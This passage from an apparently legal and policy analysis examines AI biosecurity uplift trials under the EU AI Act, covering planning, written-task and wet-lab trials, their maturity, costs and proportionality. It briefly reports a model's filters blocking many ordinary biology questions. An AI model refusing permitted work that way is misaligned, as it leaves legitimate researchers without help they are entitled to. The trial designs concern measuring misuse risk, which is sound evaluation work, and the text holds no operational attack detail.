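Paskov and colleagues counted more broadly, discussing 16 studies from all fields, including six on biology and seven on misuse. Nine had been published, four were under review, and proprietary or security concerns were expected to keep the other three unpublished. This count leaves out all studies since the summer of 2025 and probably most of the developers' own trials, because only one interviewee worked for an AI company. The public record is therefore incomplete, and nobody outside the companies can say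 how much is missing.

### Amazon's planning trial

Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon or the consultancy Nemesys Insights, also ran by far the largest planning trial. 527 people with little relevant training wrote attack plans, about 140 of them on biology. One group planned for a day with only a search engine, then returned on a second day to revise their plans with a model that Amazon had not yet released. Another group took part only on the first day, without the model. A third had the model from the start. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which participants had used the model.

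The researchers counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons and was at least 10% of the scoring scale. It also had to appear both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans. Only the improvement in radiological plans met this test. The developer then retrained the model and updated its content filters. According to the paper, the model stayed below the limits in a second round of testing.

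The trial is good evidence that a developer can test hundreds of people before a release and act on the result, but weaker evidence that the result was right. Gupta and colleagues call the trial randomised, but they describe only an attempt to balance the groups by experience with AI. No group revised its plans without the model, so the four extra hours may explain some of the improvement on the second day. The pass rule is also lenient. A model fails only if both comparisons show uplift, so it could greatly help people who start from nothing and still pass if it did little to improve a finished plan.

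For biology, the comparison of plans written from scratch could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, and the correction for multiple comparisons raises that threshold. The finding of "no material uplift" therefore does not rule out a moderate effect.

### Applying the five criteria

The five criteria for an evaluation method were availability, proof in practice, recognition by leading experts, a protocol that others can repeat, and economic feasibility. Proof in practice is the hardest to apply to a measurement. A filter is proven if it catches dust, but a trial can run smoothly and still produce a misleading result. Researchers need evidence that a trial detects uplift where it exists, that repeating the trial gives a similar result, and that its scores are at least somewhat related to what people could do outside the test.

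| | Short planning trials | Long written-task trials | Wet-lab trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available to developers | Yes: four developers have reported one | Yes: suitable question sets exist | Barely: one team has run a large one |
| Proved in practice | Partly: developers have acted on results, but nobody has replicated them | Partly: a large effect, but mostly from ten people | No: one large trial, with very few successes |
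| Recognised by experts | Partly: many doubt that a plan reflects real ability | Partly: the same doubt applies | Yes, as the most realistic form |
| Repeatable from a protocol | Partly: Amazon published its design, but Anthropic withholds its rubrics | Mostly: fixed questions with fixed answers | Partly: pre-registered, but nobody has repeated it |
| Economically feasible | Yes | Yes | Yes for large developers, doubtful for small ones |
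| Level | State of the art, narrowly | State of science, narrowly | State of science |

Planning trials qualify as state of the art mainly because developers have used them to make decisions. Anthropic's trial contributed to the stricter safeguards on Opus 4, and Amazon changed a model after its own trial. Modest evidence also suggests that planning trials can detect uplift, because people with Opus 4 outscored people with the weaker Sonnet 4, who outscored people with only the internet. But this verdict covers only whether a model helps people write better plans. It also doesn't extend to every use of the method, so a trial with nine people per group is still a poor basis for calling a model safe.

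Written-task trials are easier to repeat. Reflection tested Beam on several question sets from SecureBio, and another team could give similar questions to new groups of novices and score the answers the same way. But there has been only one recent trial of this kind. A court could reasonably swap the verdicts on planning trials and written-task trials, since developers have used planning trials more, while written-task trials have the better protocol.

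Experts widely recognise wet-lab trials, but the trials have rarely been used. METR's post, by a researcher on Active Site's trial, suggests that randomised trial results may be "first among equals" in the evidence on risk. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) relies partly on that trial when it concludes that uplift may be much greater in digital analysis than in physical laboratory work. Under TeleTrusT's scheme, though, strong expert recognition can't make up for a lack of use.

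Wet-lab trials are also unproven as a way to test a particular model, which is what Article 55 would use them for. According to METR's post, Active Site's trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work, and developers launched four new frontier models while it was running. Nobody has published a wet-lab trial of that size that tested a model before its release.

### Is an uplift trial just an ordinary randomised trial?

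Medical researchers have used randomised trials since the 1940s, and few people doubt that random assignment can isolate cause and effect. On one view, uplift trials are state of the art because a developer that runs one is only applying a proven method to a new product, as a drug company does with each new drug.

The number of organisations that have run trials supports this view. They include RAND, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Amazon, Reflection, Los Alamos, Active Site, and Scale AI with SecureBio. This is a small group, but under the Kalkar decision a state-of-the-art method doesn't need general acceptance. The Code also lists human uplift studies among its examples of evaluation methods.

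Developers also need uplift trials, which are the obvious way to find out whether a model improves a user's laboratory work. Beam answered 61% of the questions correctly on a test about human pathogens, while the reference score for human experts was 31%. But Reflection acknowledges in the *Beam Model Technical Report* that its biology benchmarks don't directly measure improvement in laboratory work.

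But the history of randomised trials supports only part of this argument. Random assignment can show that a model caused a difference in scores, but whether those scores reflect the risk depends on the task, the scoring and the threshold, which are new and vary from team to team. The Code's list is also weak evidence of maturity, because it includes simulations and models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave, and some of these methods are at least as experimental as uplift trials.

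The first argument for calling uplift trials state of science is that they lack a shared protocol. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* says the evaluation of advanced AI has "virtually no established standards of best practice" and offers its recommendations as a starting point for standards.

Thresholds are still unsettled, and Anthropic and Amazon clearly disagree about how large an uplift has to be before it matters. Anthropic accepted Sonnet 4's result because the ratio of 1.7 was below its limit, but the gain of 17 percentage points is well above Amazon's minimum of 10% of the scale. Sonnet 4 might still have passed Amazon's test, which has further conditions.

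No published trial has repeated another team's trial with new participants. This is a serious gap because effects in the social and behavioural sciences typically shrink by more than half when replicated, according to research that the guidelines cite. If the gain in the 2026 written-task trial shrank by half, novices with models would still be more than twice as accurate as those without. Halving the gain in the laboratory would reduce the estimated uplift from 1.4 to about 1.2, which only a very large trial could distinguish from no effect.

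Few people know how to run these trials. When Paskov and colleagues asked for further contacts, later interviewees often recommended people who were already on the list. They also found that research teams keep reinventing methods because they have little shared infrastructure. Their account is itself provisional, since RAND published a version of it, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), as a working paper that may not have been formally peer reviewed.

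These are good reasons to keep classifying wet-lab trials as state of science. They are weaker reasons to deny that planning trials are state of the art, because a method can be state of the art before its users agree on a standard. The most serious objection to planning trials is the lack of replication, which is why they only narrowly qualify as state of the art.

### Does rarity show that a method is immature?

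Some mature tests are rarely run. Aviation authorities require the manufacturer of a large airliner to show that everyone could leave a full cabin within 90 seconds, and manufacturers have traditionally done this with volunteers. These demonstrations are infrequent because new types of airliner are rare and volunteers can get hurt. But the method is well established, and the rules specify the lighting, the mix of passengers and how many exits they may use.

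Cost explains less of the rarity of uplift trials than one might expect. METR's post puts the cost of Active Site's trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for a leading virology benchmark and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. It names a shortage of talent as the main barrier, especially of people who can manage a trial's operations. This shortage bears on how mature uplift trials are, since a developer can't easily buy a trial when hardly anyone offers to run one.

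Developers may also not want uplift trials, because they have to pay for the trial, wait for the result and then possibly delay a release or restrict a model. With so little demand, few teams have a reason to learn how to run them. If regulators took the rarity of these trials as proof that the method is immature, developers could keep it from maturing by not running them.

The small number of trials still matters indirectly, because researchers find a method's faults by using it. The Los Alamos researchers learned that their task was too easy, and Hong and colleagues learned that molecular cloning was far harder for novices than they had assumed. Both teams could now design a better trial, but neither has published one. A regulator should therefore give little weight to the number of trials and much more to what they have shown about the method, which for wet-lab trials is not yet enough.

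### Do disputes show that a method is unproven?

The Kalkar decision requires agencies and courts to enter into experts' disputes about the state of the art, which implies that experts will disagree about it. Doctors also argue for years about clinical trials, for example over whether a result applies to older patients or whether a benefit justifies the side effects. They can do so without doubting that the trial measured what it was meant to measure.

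Much of the disagreement about Active Site's trial is of this kind. People can accept its main result and still disagree about what it means for newer models. Researchers also disagree about whether to test novices or experts. Gupta and colleagues exclude experts, arguing that they could already plan an attack without a model, while other researchers worry most about experts. This disagreement doesn't make a trial on either group unreliable.

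The dispute about written plans is more damaging, because it concerns what the score means. A well-known warning comes from medicine. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting them to prevent deaths. A large randomised trial then found that two of the drugs increased deaths. An equally rigorous trial that measured only heartbeats would have made those drugs look successful.

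A plan's score could mislead in a similar way, in either direction. In the 2026 written-task trial, novices with models were reportedly 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (the plain ratio of accuracies is about 3.4). With some of the same models, the estimated uplift in the laboratory was only 1.4. The participants and tasks were different, so the gap doesn't prove that written scores are useless. But a developer that relies on a planning trial should explain why it expects plan quality to indicate the risk, and a regulator should not accept the score without that explanation.

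### How the answer depends on the definition

Wet-lab trials have the best claim to be state of the art under the Code's Glossary, which does not mention proof in practice. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes its trial as the largest and longest in-person randomised trial on AI and biology, which places it at the forefront of research. A planning trial with nine people per group looks much less advanced now that Amazon has tested hundreds. The Code's separate rules on quality would still apply, and a wet-lab trial with only nine successes would have trouble meeting the requirement for statistical power.

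Article 55's phrase "standardised protocols" leads to a different answer, which depends on how strictly the phrase is read. If it requires an accepted protocol, none of the three forms qualifies as long as the available protocols are only proposals. On a looser reading, a trial can qualify if its team fixes the procedure in advance and records it well enough for others to repeat.

Active Site's pre-registered trial comes close to this. Amazon's trial had written rules for recruitment, scoring and thresholds, but the paper prints only excerpts from its scoring guidelines and numbers some of its criteria inconsistently, so another team would find the trial harder to follow. Anthropic's trials might also qualify, because a protocol can be standardised without being public, though Anthropic would have to show its protocol to the AI Office.

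If the Court of Justice read "state of the art" as German lawyers do and took the looser view of "standardised", a well-run planning trial could count as state of the art under Article 55 today. A wet-lab trial would count only if the Court, like the Glossary, did not require practical proof. The classification alone would not oblige a developer to run either kind of trial, because Article 55 doesn't require every state-of-the-art method.

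### What would make wet-lab trials state of the art?

A replication would help most, with a second team giving the same tasks to new novices and first checking whether the control arm performed similarly. In Active Site's trial, five of the 76 people without models finished the core tasks, which is consistent with a true success rate of about 2% to 15%. If 40% of the second control arm succeeded, the result would depend heavily on the recruits or the laboratory, and nobody could safely compare one trial with another. Even a reliable figure for the control arm would be valuable, because the virologists whom Parry and colleagues surveyed had expected 30% of Active Site's control arm to succeed.

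The second team could also add an arm in which participants can ask an experienced biologist for advice. If those participants did no better than people with only the internet, the task could not detect useful help, and a finding of no uplift from a model would mean very little. If they did much better, the same finding would be more reassuring. Drug researchers do the same when they include an established drug to check that a trial can detect a real effect.

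Other teams would need a full protocol, including the scoring rules and instructions for staff. Active Site's tasks used harmless materials, so it could probably publish more of its protocol than a developer could of a rubric for attack plans. An independent body could hold any details too sensitive to release.

METR's post proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that developers run on each model between trials. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model to a trial is fairly simple. Regular trials would give the method a record of use, and a developer could join one without building its own laboratory. The proposal depends on developers being able to tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, which doesn't work for open models. Reflection says its own wet-lab trials are in the early stages, but it can't recall copies of Beam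 that people have already downloaded.

Adoption by a standards body would settle the argument about the word "standardised" and might eventually help make wet-lab trials a generally accepted rule. However, a method can be state of the art without being adopted this way. Adoption would also be a poor substitute for replication, since adopting Active Site's protocol, for example, would add no evidence that the method works.

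Trials with trained biologists are further behind, because researchers first have to define success for people who can already do the basic tasks. METR's post recommends piloting such designs now, so that researchers have time to improve them before anyone depends on the results.

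## Would a proportionality test excuse developers from running them?

Even a mature method can impose a greater burden than its results justify. EU law handles this with a proportionality test, under which a burden must be suitable, necessary and not excessive for its aim. Expense would rarely excuse a large developer from running an uplift trial, because a trial costs very little compared with the company's revenue. Delay is a better argument, but mostly for running the trial at a different time. A developer has the best case for skipping a trial if it already protects its model as though the model were dangerous. That case no longer holds once the developer wants to relax the protections, the model approaches a higher danger level, or the developer publishes the model's weights.

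### The three steps

The Court of Justice applied the proportionality test in case C-331/88, *Fedesa* (1990), to an EU ban on giving certain hormones to farm animals. Companies in the veterinary drug trade argued that the hormones were safe. The Court considered whether the ban suited its aim, whether a less burdensome measure would have worked as well, and whether the ban's disadvantages were out of proportion to its aim. It upheld the ban even though national authorities disagreed about the danger, and accepted that an important aim can justify heavy financial losses for some businesses.

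The hormone ban was legislation, and the Court gives lawmakers wide discretion. It might look more closely if the AI Office told a single developer to run an uplift trial before releasing a model.

The trial would first have to be suitable, meaning able to answer the question. A trial with nine people per arm might not be suitable, because it can hardly distinguish a harmless model from one that triples a low success rate. A developer therefore can't make a trial proportionate just by making it small. The developer could also object that a wet-lab trial is unsuitable because the method is still state of science.

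The trial would then have to be necessary. Benchmark results would make it unnecessary for a model that did worse than older public models on every biology test, but not for a model that outperformed specialists.

A court would weigh the burden against the aim only if a trial passed the first two steps. Most arguments about money and delay belong in this third step.

### What the AI Act and the Code weigh

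Article 56(2)(d) of the AI Act requires the measures in a code of practice for assessing and managing systemic risks to be proportionate to those risks and to take their severity and probability into account. It doesn't mention the cost of the measures to the developer. This kind of proportionality can increase a developer's burden as well as reduce it, since a graver risk justifies more testing.

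The Code's recitals, as Samwald and colleagues set them out, follow the same approach. Recital (c) ties the degree of scrutiny to the systemic risks at each point in a model's life. Under recital (a), developers will often need state-of-the-art measures, but they can use something less advanced if that is enough to rule out the risk "conclusively". Poor benchmark results might be enough for a weak model, but a small trial without a significant result would not be enough for a strong one.

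The Code defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary", which covers only the first two steps of the EU proportionality test. A developer can still argue that a trial would be excessive, because proportionality is a general principle of EU law and binds the AI Office regardless of the Code's wording. But the definition itself does not provide for the developer to weigh its own costs.

Two other recitals make a cost argument harder to make. According to recital (e), assessing systemic risk merits "significant investment of time and resources", and companies can save effort by sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure. A company that objects to the price of a trial could therefore be told that it should have shared one. Recital (g) refers to the precautionary principle for cases where the data don't yet allow a complete assessment, so a developer can't treat a lack of evidence as a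 reason to do nothing.

The rules give small firms more leeway. Under Recital 109 of the AI Act, compliance should take account of a provider's size, and the simplified routes for small and medium-sized companies should not involve excessive cost. Recital (h) of the Code applies the same principle to these companies and to somewhat larger "small mid-caps". In practice, the Code lets these firms write less detailed Model Reports and ask the AI Office for help with external evaluations, but they must still evaluate their models.

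Recitals only guide interpretation, so none of these passages settles a case alone. Together they suggest that a developer would do better to argue that the risk is low than to argue that the trial is expensive.

### Laws that name the cost

Other EU laws mention cost explicitly. Article 32 of the GDPR lists "the costs of implementation" among the factors a company considers when choosing measures to protect personal data. Article 21 of the NIS2 Directive, which covers network security at important organisations, also names the cost of implementation, along with the organisation's size and exposure to risk. Under the Industrial Emissions Directive, factories must meet standards based on the "best available techniques", and a technique is available only if the industry can use it under economically viable conditions.

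Article 55 has no cost clause, and its absence gives developers little help. Lawmakers could have included one, as they did in the GDPR, if they wanted companies to weigh cost when choosing how to evaluate a model. Cost can still matter in the last step of the general proportionality test, but a company would have to raise it as an objection, whereas under the GDPR it is part of the ordinary choice of measures.

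The cost clause in the Industrial Emissions Directive is based on what is viable for the whole sector, so it doesn't protect a company just because a measure is expensive for that company. Under a similar rule, if most developers of advanced models could afford a trial, it would be treated as available to all of them.

British safety law favours precaution more strongly. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a miner had died when an unsupported section of an underground roadway gave way. The statute excused the employer if a precaution was not reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Asquith said the risk had to be weighed against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, that the precaution required. The employer escaped liability only if it showed a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant in relation to the sacrifice. A precaution is therefore still compulsory when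 the sacrifice only somewhat outweighs the risk.

A proportionality test weighs the cost of testing a particular model against how dangerous that model might be. A developer that objects to the cost of testing every release on hundreds of people makes a mistake similar to the Coal Board's. The Board pointed to the expense of supporting every roadway in its mines, even though some roadways needed support much more than others.

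*Edwards* is British law, but the European Commission has challenged Britain's "reasonably practicable" clause in the EU's Court of Justice, arguing that it gave employers too much leeway under an EU directive on safety at work. The court dismissed the action in 2007 (case C-127/05) because the Commission had not proved its claim. A British court applying *Edwards* to an AI developer would probably reject an excuse based on cost more readily than an EU court would, though the question does not currently arise under any British law.

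### What a trial costs

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. METR's February 2026 post gives costs for two biology benchmarks, one higher than the trial's and one lower.

The yearly costs of benchmarks and uplift trials are closer than their prices suggest. Developers can rerun a benchmark on each new model, but METR's post points out that much of a benchmark's value lay in showing that models were still worse than experts, and that models now overtake experts on most benchmarks within months. A developer then has to pay for a new benchmark.

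Whether $1.9 million is a lot depends on who pays. The percentages below are calculated for two developers, one with annualised revenue of $47 billion, which was Anthropic's figure in May 2026, and one with revenue of $10 million. The second trial is the 712-participant trial that could reliably detect a rise in the success rate from 6% to 12%. Its cost is estimated by assuming that costs grow in proportion to the number of participants.

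| | Revenue of $47 billion | Revenue of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Trial like Active Site's ($1.9 million) | 0.004% | 19% |
| Trial with 712 people (about $8.8 million) | 0.02% | 88% |

The large developer takes in $1.9 million, or 0.004% of its annualised revenue, about every 21 minutes. It may still be losing money, and annualised revenue extrapolates from a short period, but no plausible correction would make 0.004% an excessive burden.

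For the small developer, the same trial could mean laying off staff. But comparing the cost with revenue exaggerates the hardship, because a company with such a model must have found the money to train it. Under the AI Act, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second and costs $2 an hour to rent, that much training costs about $14 million. A $1.9 million trial would then add about 14% to the cost of the final training run, which is a serious but not absurd expense for investors to cover. The $14 million also excludes salaries and failed experiments.

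A small developer could also choose a cheaper kind of trial. If 200 people each spent 16 hours on a written plan at $50 an hour, their pay would come to $160,000, or 1.6% of the firm's revenue, before the cost of graders and organisers. Such a trial reveals less about practical ability than laboratory work does, but a company that can afford it can't claim that every uplift trial is too expensive.

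Skilled people are scarcer than money, and even a large developer can't immediately hire a team that doesn't exist. This is a reasonable excuse for not having run a wet-lab trial this year, but it weakens each year that the developer makes no effort to train or fund such a team.

### Waiting costs more than testing

Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks of laboratory sessions, twice the 20 business days the Code gives as an example of enough time for most evaluations. According to METR's post, developers typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release.

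If a new model would add 5% to the large developer's yearly revenue, or $2.35 billion, postponing its release by eight weeks would cost about $360 million, roughly 190 times the price of the trial. Even if the model added only 1%, the delay would cost 38 times as much as the trial. Some customers would buy later, which reduces the loss, but others might move to a competitor and stay there.

The same figures show roughly how useful a trial has to be. A $1.9 million trial is worth its price if it reduces the chance of an outbreak that causes $1 trillion in damage by about two in a million. If the trial also causes a delay costing $360 million, it has to reduce that chance by about 0.036 percentage points. The forecasters who predicted Active Site's results gave a final median estimate of 0.2% for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, so the trial would have to remove almost a fifth of that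 risk to justify the delay.

This calculation is crude, because the forecasts are uncertain, a worst case could cost far more than $1 trillion, and revenue that one company loses to another is not a loss to society. But it helps explain why a law could reasonably require a trial without making every release wait for one. Delaying a release would also delay access for users, including researchers who might use the model to develop medicines.

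Delay is therefore mainly an argument about when to run a trial. A developer can prepare the tasks and recruit participants while the model is still in training, then test a nearly finished version, as Anthropic has done. It can also release the model with strong safeguards and run the trial afterwards. Under the EU test, these are less burdensome ways to reach the same aim, so the developer would struggle to show that its only options are a long delay or no trial.

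### If safeguards are already in place

Suppose a developer assumes that its model could help a novice with dangerous biology, so it blocks risky requests, monitors accounts and lets only vetted researchers use the full version. The developer would keep these safeguards if a trial found large uplift, and would probably keep them even if it found little, since its next model might be more dangerous. The trial would then take $1.9 million and scarce staff away from other safety work without changing the developer's decision.

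This is the best argument for an exemption. It fits the precautionary principle, which favours acting before the danger is certain, and Anthropic's decision after Opus 4 to stop testing novices and turn to experts. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* also lends it some support by claiming that regulators and designers don't currently use uplift studies for "go/no-go" decisions.

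The argument holds only if the safeguards work. Under Appendix 3.3 of the Code, the more a developer relies on a safeguard, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard. Measure 7.3 also requires the developer to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the model at its full ability. So a developer that skips a trial still has to estimate what the unprotected model could do. It can use benchmarks and expert judgement, but should then state how uncertain the estimate is.

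A trial could also change a decision about relaxing the safeguards. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 launched with filters so strict that they blocked many ordinary biology questions. An update in August 2026 cut those false blocks by about 85%, and in September the company began to give vetted life-science professionals more access. A better filter can let through harmless questions and still stop dangerous ones, so fewer false blocks don't necessarily mean weaker protection, but the new filter needs to be tested. A trial could give one group the model with the old filter and another group the model with the new one, and measure whether the second group got more help with a task that resembles misuse.

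A trial could save the developer money. If it showed that a model gave novices little practical help even without filters, the developer would have a good reason to stop blocking some legitimate work. Without such evidence, the developer may have to choose between frustrating biologists and taking a risk it can't measure.

The question comes up again at higher risk tiers. Measure 4.1 requires companies that define risk tiers to include at least one that the model has not reached. Safeguards designed to stop novices may not be enough for the next tier, for instance if a model could replace a specialist in a team with money and training. A trial with experts would be relevant to deciding whether stronger safeguards are needed. But the method is least developed for expert trials, so a developer could fairly argue that nobody can yet run one in a laboratory well enough to justify the burden.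 This argument would be weaker for written trials with experts, which Anthropic has run several times.

Most of the argument fails if the developer plans to publish the model's weights, because it can't rely on its safeguards after publication. The only decision left is whether to publish, and a trial that finds large uplift could change it. The Code lists staged access, in which the developer holds back the weights at first, as an example of a safety measure. The developer could earn some income during the trial by selling access through its own servers, then publish the weights if the result is reassuring.

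Measure 7.2 requires a Model Report to state the foreseeable conditions under which the case for releasing the model would no longer hold. A regulator can ask a developer that skips a trial because of its safeguards to list any relaxation of those safeguards as such a condition. If the developer refuses, its claim that no trial result could change its decisions is hard to believe.

### Can developers share a trial?

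METR's proposal for in-depth trials about twice a year would fit the Code's timetable, because Measure 7.6 requires signatories to update the Model Report for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Each trial could inform the next update. For periods when regulators need constant evidence, METR also raises the possibility of a "continuous" trial that keeps recruiting participants and gives them new models as those models are released.

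With trials at such intervals, a model may be on the market for some months before anyone finds out it is more dangerous than expected. The post therefore excludes cases where the stakes are too high, the next trial is too far away, or the release can't be reversed.

Testing several models in one trial reduces the cost per model. If five developers ran separate two-arm trials, they would need ten groups of participants. If they shared a control arm, they would need six, which is 40% fewer. They could save more by putting all their models in one arm, as Hong and colleagues did with models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. But the result wouldn't show which model helped, so it would be weak evidence about any single developer's product.

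A sensible compromise would start with the combined arm, in which participants can use all the models. If they gained little, each model alone would probably add little too, and nobody would need to test the models separately. If they gained a lot, the developers could pay for separate arms to find out which models contributed. The first stage would need enough participants to rule out a large effect, because otherwise an inconclusive result would excuse every developer from further testing.

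Pooled funding already exists. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes a large wet-lab study of novices that the industry body is funding with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention. The description closely matches Active Site's trial, which the forum helped to fund. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts reviews the results before publication and can affect when they come out. This review protects sensitive information, but a developer that wants to rely on a pooled trial must make sure the AI Office gets the results even if the public doesn't.

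The shared task libraries that Paskov and colleagues describe would also save each team from designing its own tasks.

### Could the state run them?

A government could run the trials itself, which would help small developers most and reduce the industry's influence over the results. The published plans for the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab, a possible candidate, don't mention uplift trials. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which reproduces the British government's announcement, says the lab will receive £100 million in public money and begin with early detection of biological threats and faster development of vaccines and treatments.

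The lab's remit may still grow. The announcement also mentions understanding and preventing biological threats, including those that AI makes possible, and Hindustan Times describes one of the lab's two aims as making sure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* says that details of the remit have yet to emerge. The lab would also have a conflict of interest in judging whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are dangerous, because it depends on the two companies for up to £200 million in promised support, mostly credits for using their models.

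The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a better fit. In a 2026 job advertisement, its chemical and biological team says that it assesses what models could contribute to misuse and how well safeguards work, and that its members include virologists and behavioural scientists. The same funding package gives the institute another £120 million, or about $160 million at the exchange rate in Reid (2026), *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (the headline misprints pounds as euros). That would pay for more than 80 trials at Active Site's price. The institute has many other uses for the money, and no source says that it plans to spend any of it on such a trial.

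A state trial would not automatically fulfil a developer's duty under EU law. The developer would still have to show that the trial covered its model, or one similar enough, and explain what the result meant for its own release.

### Reusing results and testing in tiers

A developer that wants to reuse an earlier trial has to show that the result still applies. Appendix 2 of the Code has a test for judging this, although the Code uses it for other questions. A new model counts as similarly safe if the developer foresees no materially different risk scenario, if the model scores no higher than an older reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and if nothing else suggests a materially greater risk. A trial on the older model would then be a fair guide to the new one.

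The rule also allows minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk. Because such gains can add up, a developer should compare each new model with the one it tested on people. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. Six months is long enough for a shared trial if the team and the protocol are ready.

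Under a tiered system, only some models would need expensive tests. Vanschoren (2025) proposes such a system in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The study expresses its author's view, not the Commission's. Every general-purpose model would first take fairly cheap capability tests. Models below a threshold would need no further testing unless they raised warning signs about manipulation or loss of control, or were intended for sensitive uses. The rest would go on to costlier tests for specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

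Vanschoren wrote about safety benchmarks and about how to decide which models count as having systemic risk. A third tier for uplift trials would go beyond his proposal, but it would be a natural extension because it matches the necessity test, under which a developer uses the expensive method only after the cheaper ones have failed to settle the question.

The threshold is hard to set. If a trial is required whenever a model beats human experts on biology benchmarks, nearly every new frontier model will need one, so the tiers will mainly exempt weaker models and save the largest developers very little. A regulator could add a step between the benchmarks and the trial, in which the model attempts the written version of the task alone. A model that can't write a usable protocol by itself is less likely to guide a novice through one, although a skilled user might still get more out of it.

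Developers could also free up resources for a trial by dropping less useful tests. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* notes the volume and complexity of the biosecurity tests in developers' system cards. It advises the US government's AI testing centre to rank risks by their outcomes, identify the capabilities that matter for the worst ones and build evaluations for those capabilities. On this view, running a dozen biology benchmarks doesn't by itself excuse a developer from running a trial, because it might learn more from one good trial than from the last six benchmarks.

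### Who could be excused?

No court appears to have applied a proportionality test to an uplift trial, so the following are predictions about how the arguments would fare. They assume the trial is of a kind mature enough for the law to require.

| Developer and release | Would proportionality excuse it from a trial? |
|---|---|
| Any developer, model weaker than older public models on every relevant test | Yes, because cheaper tests answer the question |
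| Large developer, closed model, strong safeguards that stay in place | Probably from a trial before each release, but less clearly from joining a periodic one |
| Large developer, closed model, safeguards about to become weaker | No |
| Large developer, closed model, close to a higher danger level | Not from a written trial with experts |
| Large developer, open weights | No, and the trial should come before the weights are public |
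| Small developer, closed model | Probably from its own wet-lab trial, but not from a shared or written one it can afford |
| Small developer, open weights | Only if the release adds little to what people can already download |

A small developer releasing open weights is the hardest case, because it is least able to afford a trial and cannot recall the weights if it makes a mistake. Its limited funds do not reduce the risk, and Article 56(2)(d) ties proportionality to the risk. If the model is the most capable one that anyone can download, the developer should keep the weights private until it can join a shared trial. If an equally capable model is already public, an attacker gains little from a second one, and a costly trial would be hard to justify. The developer would need to show that the two models are comparable on dangerous tasks, which it can do with cheaper tests than a trial on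 people.
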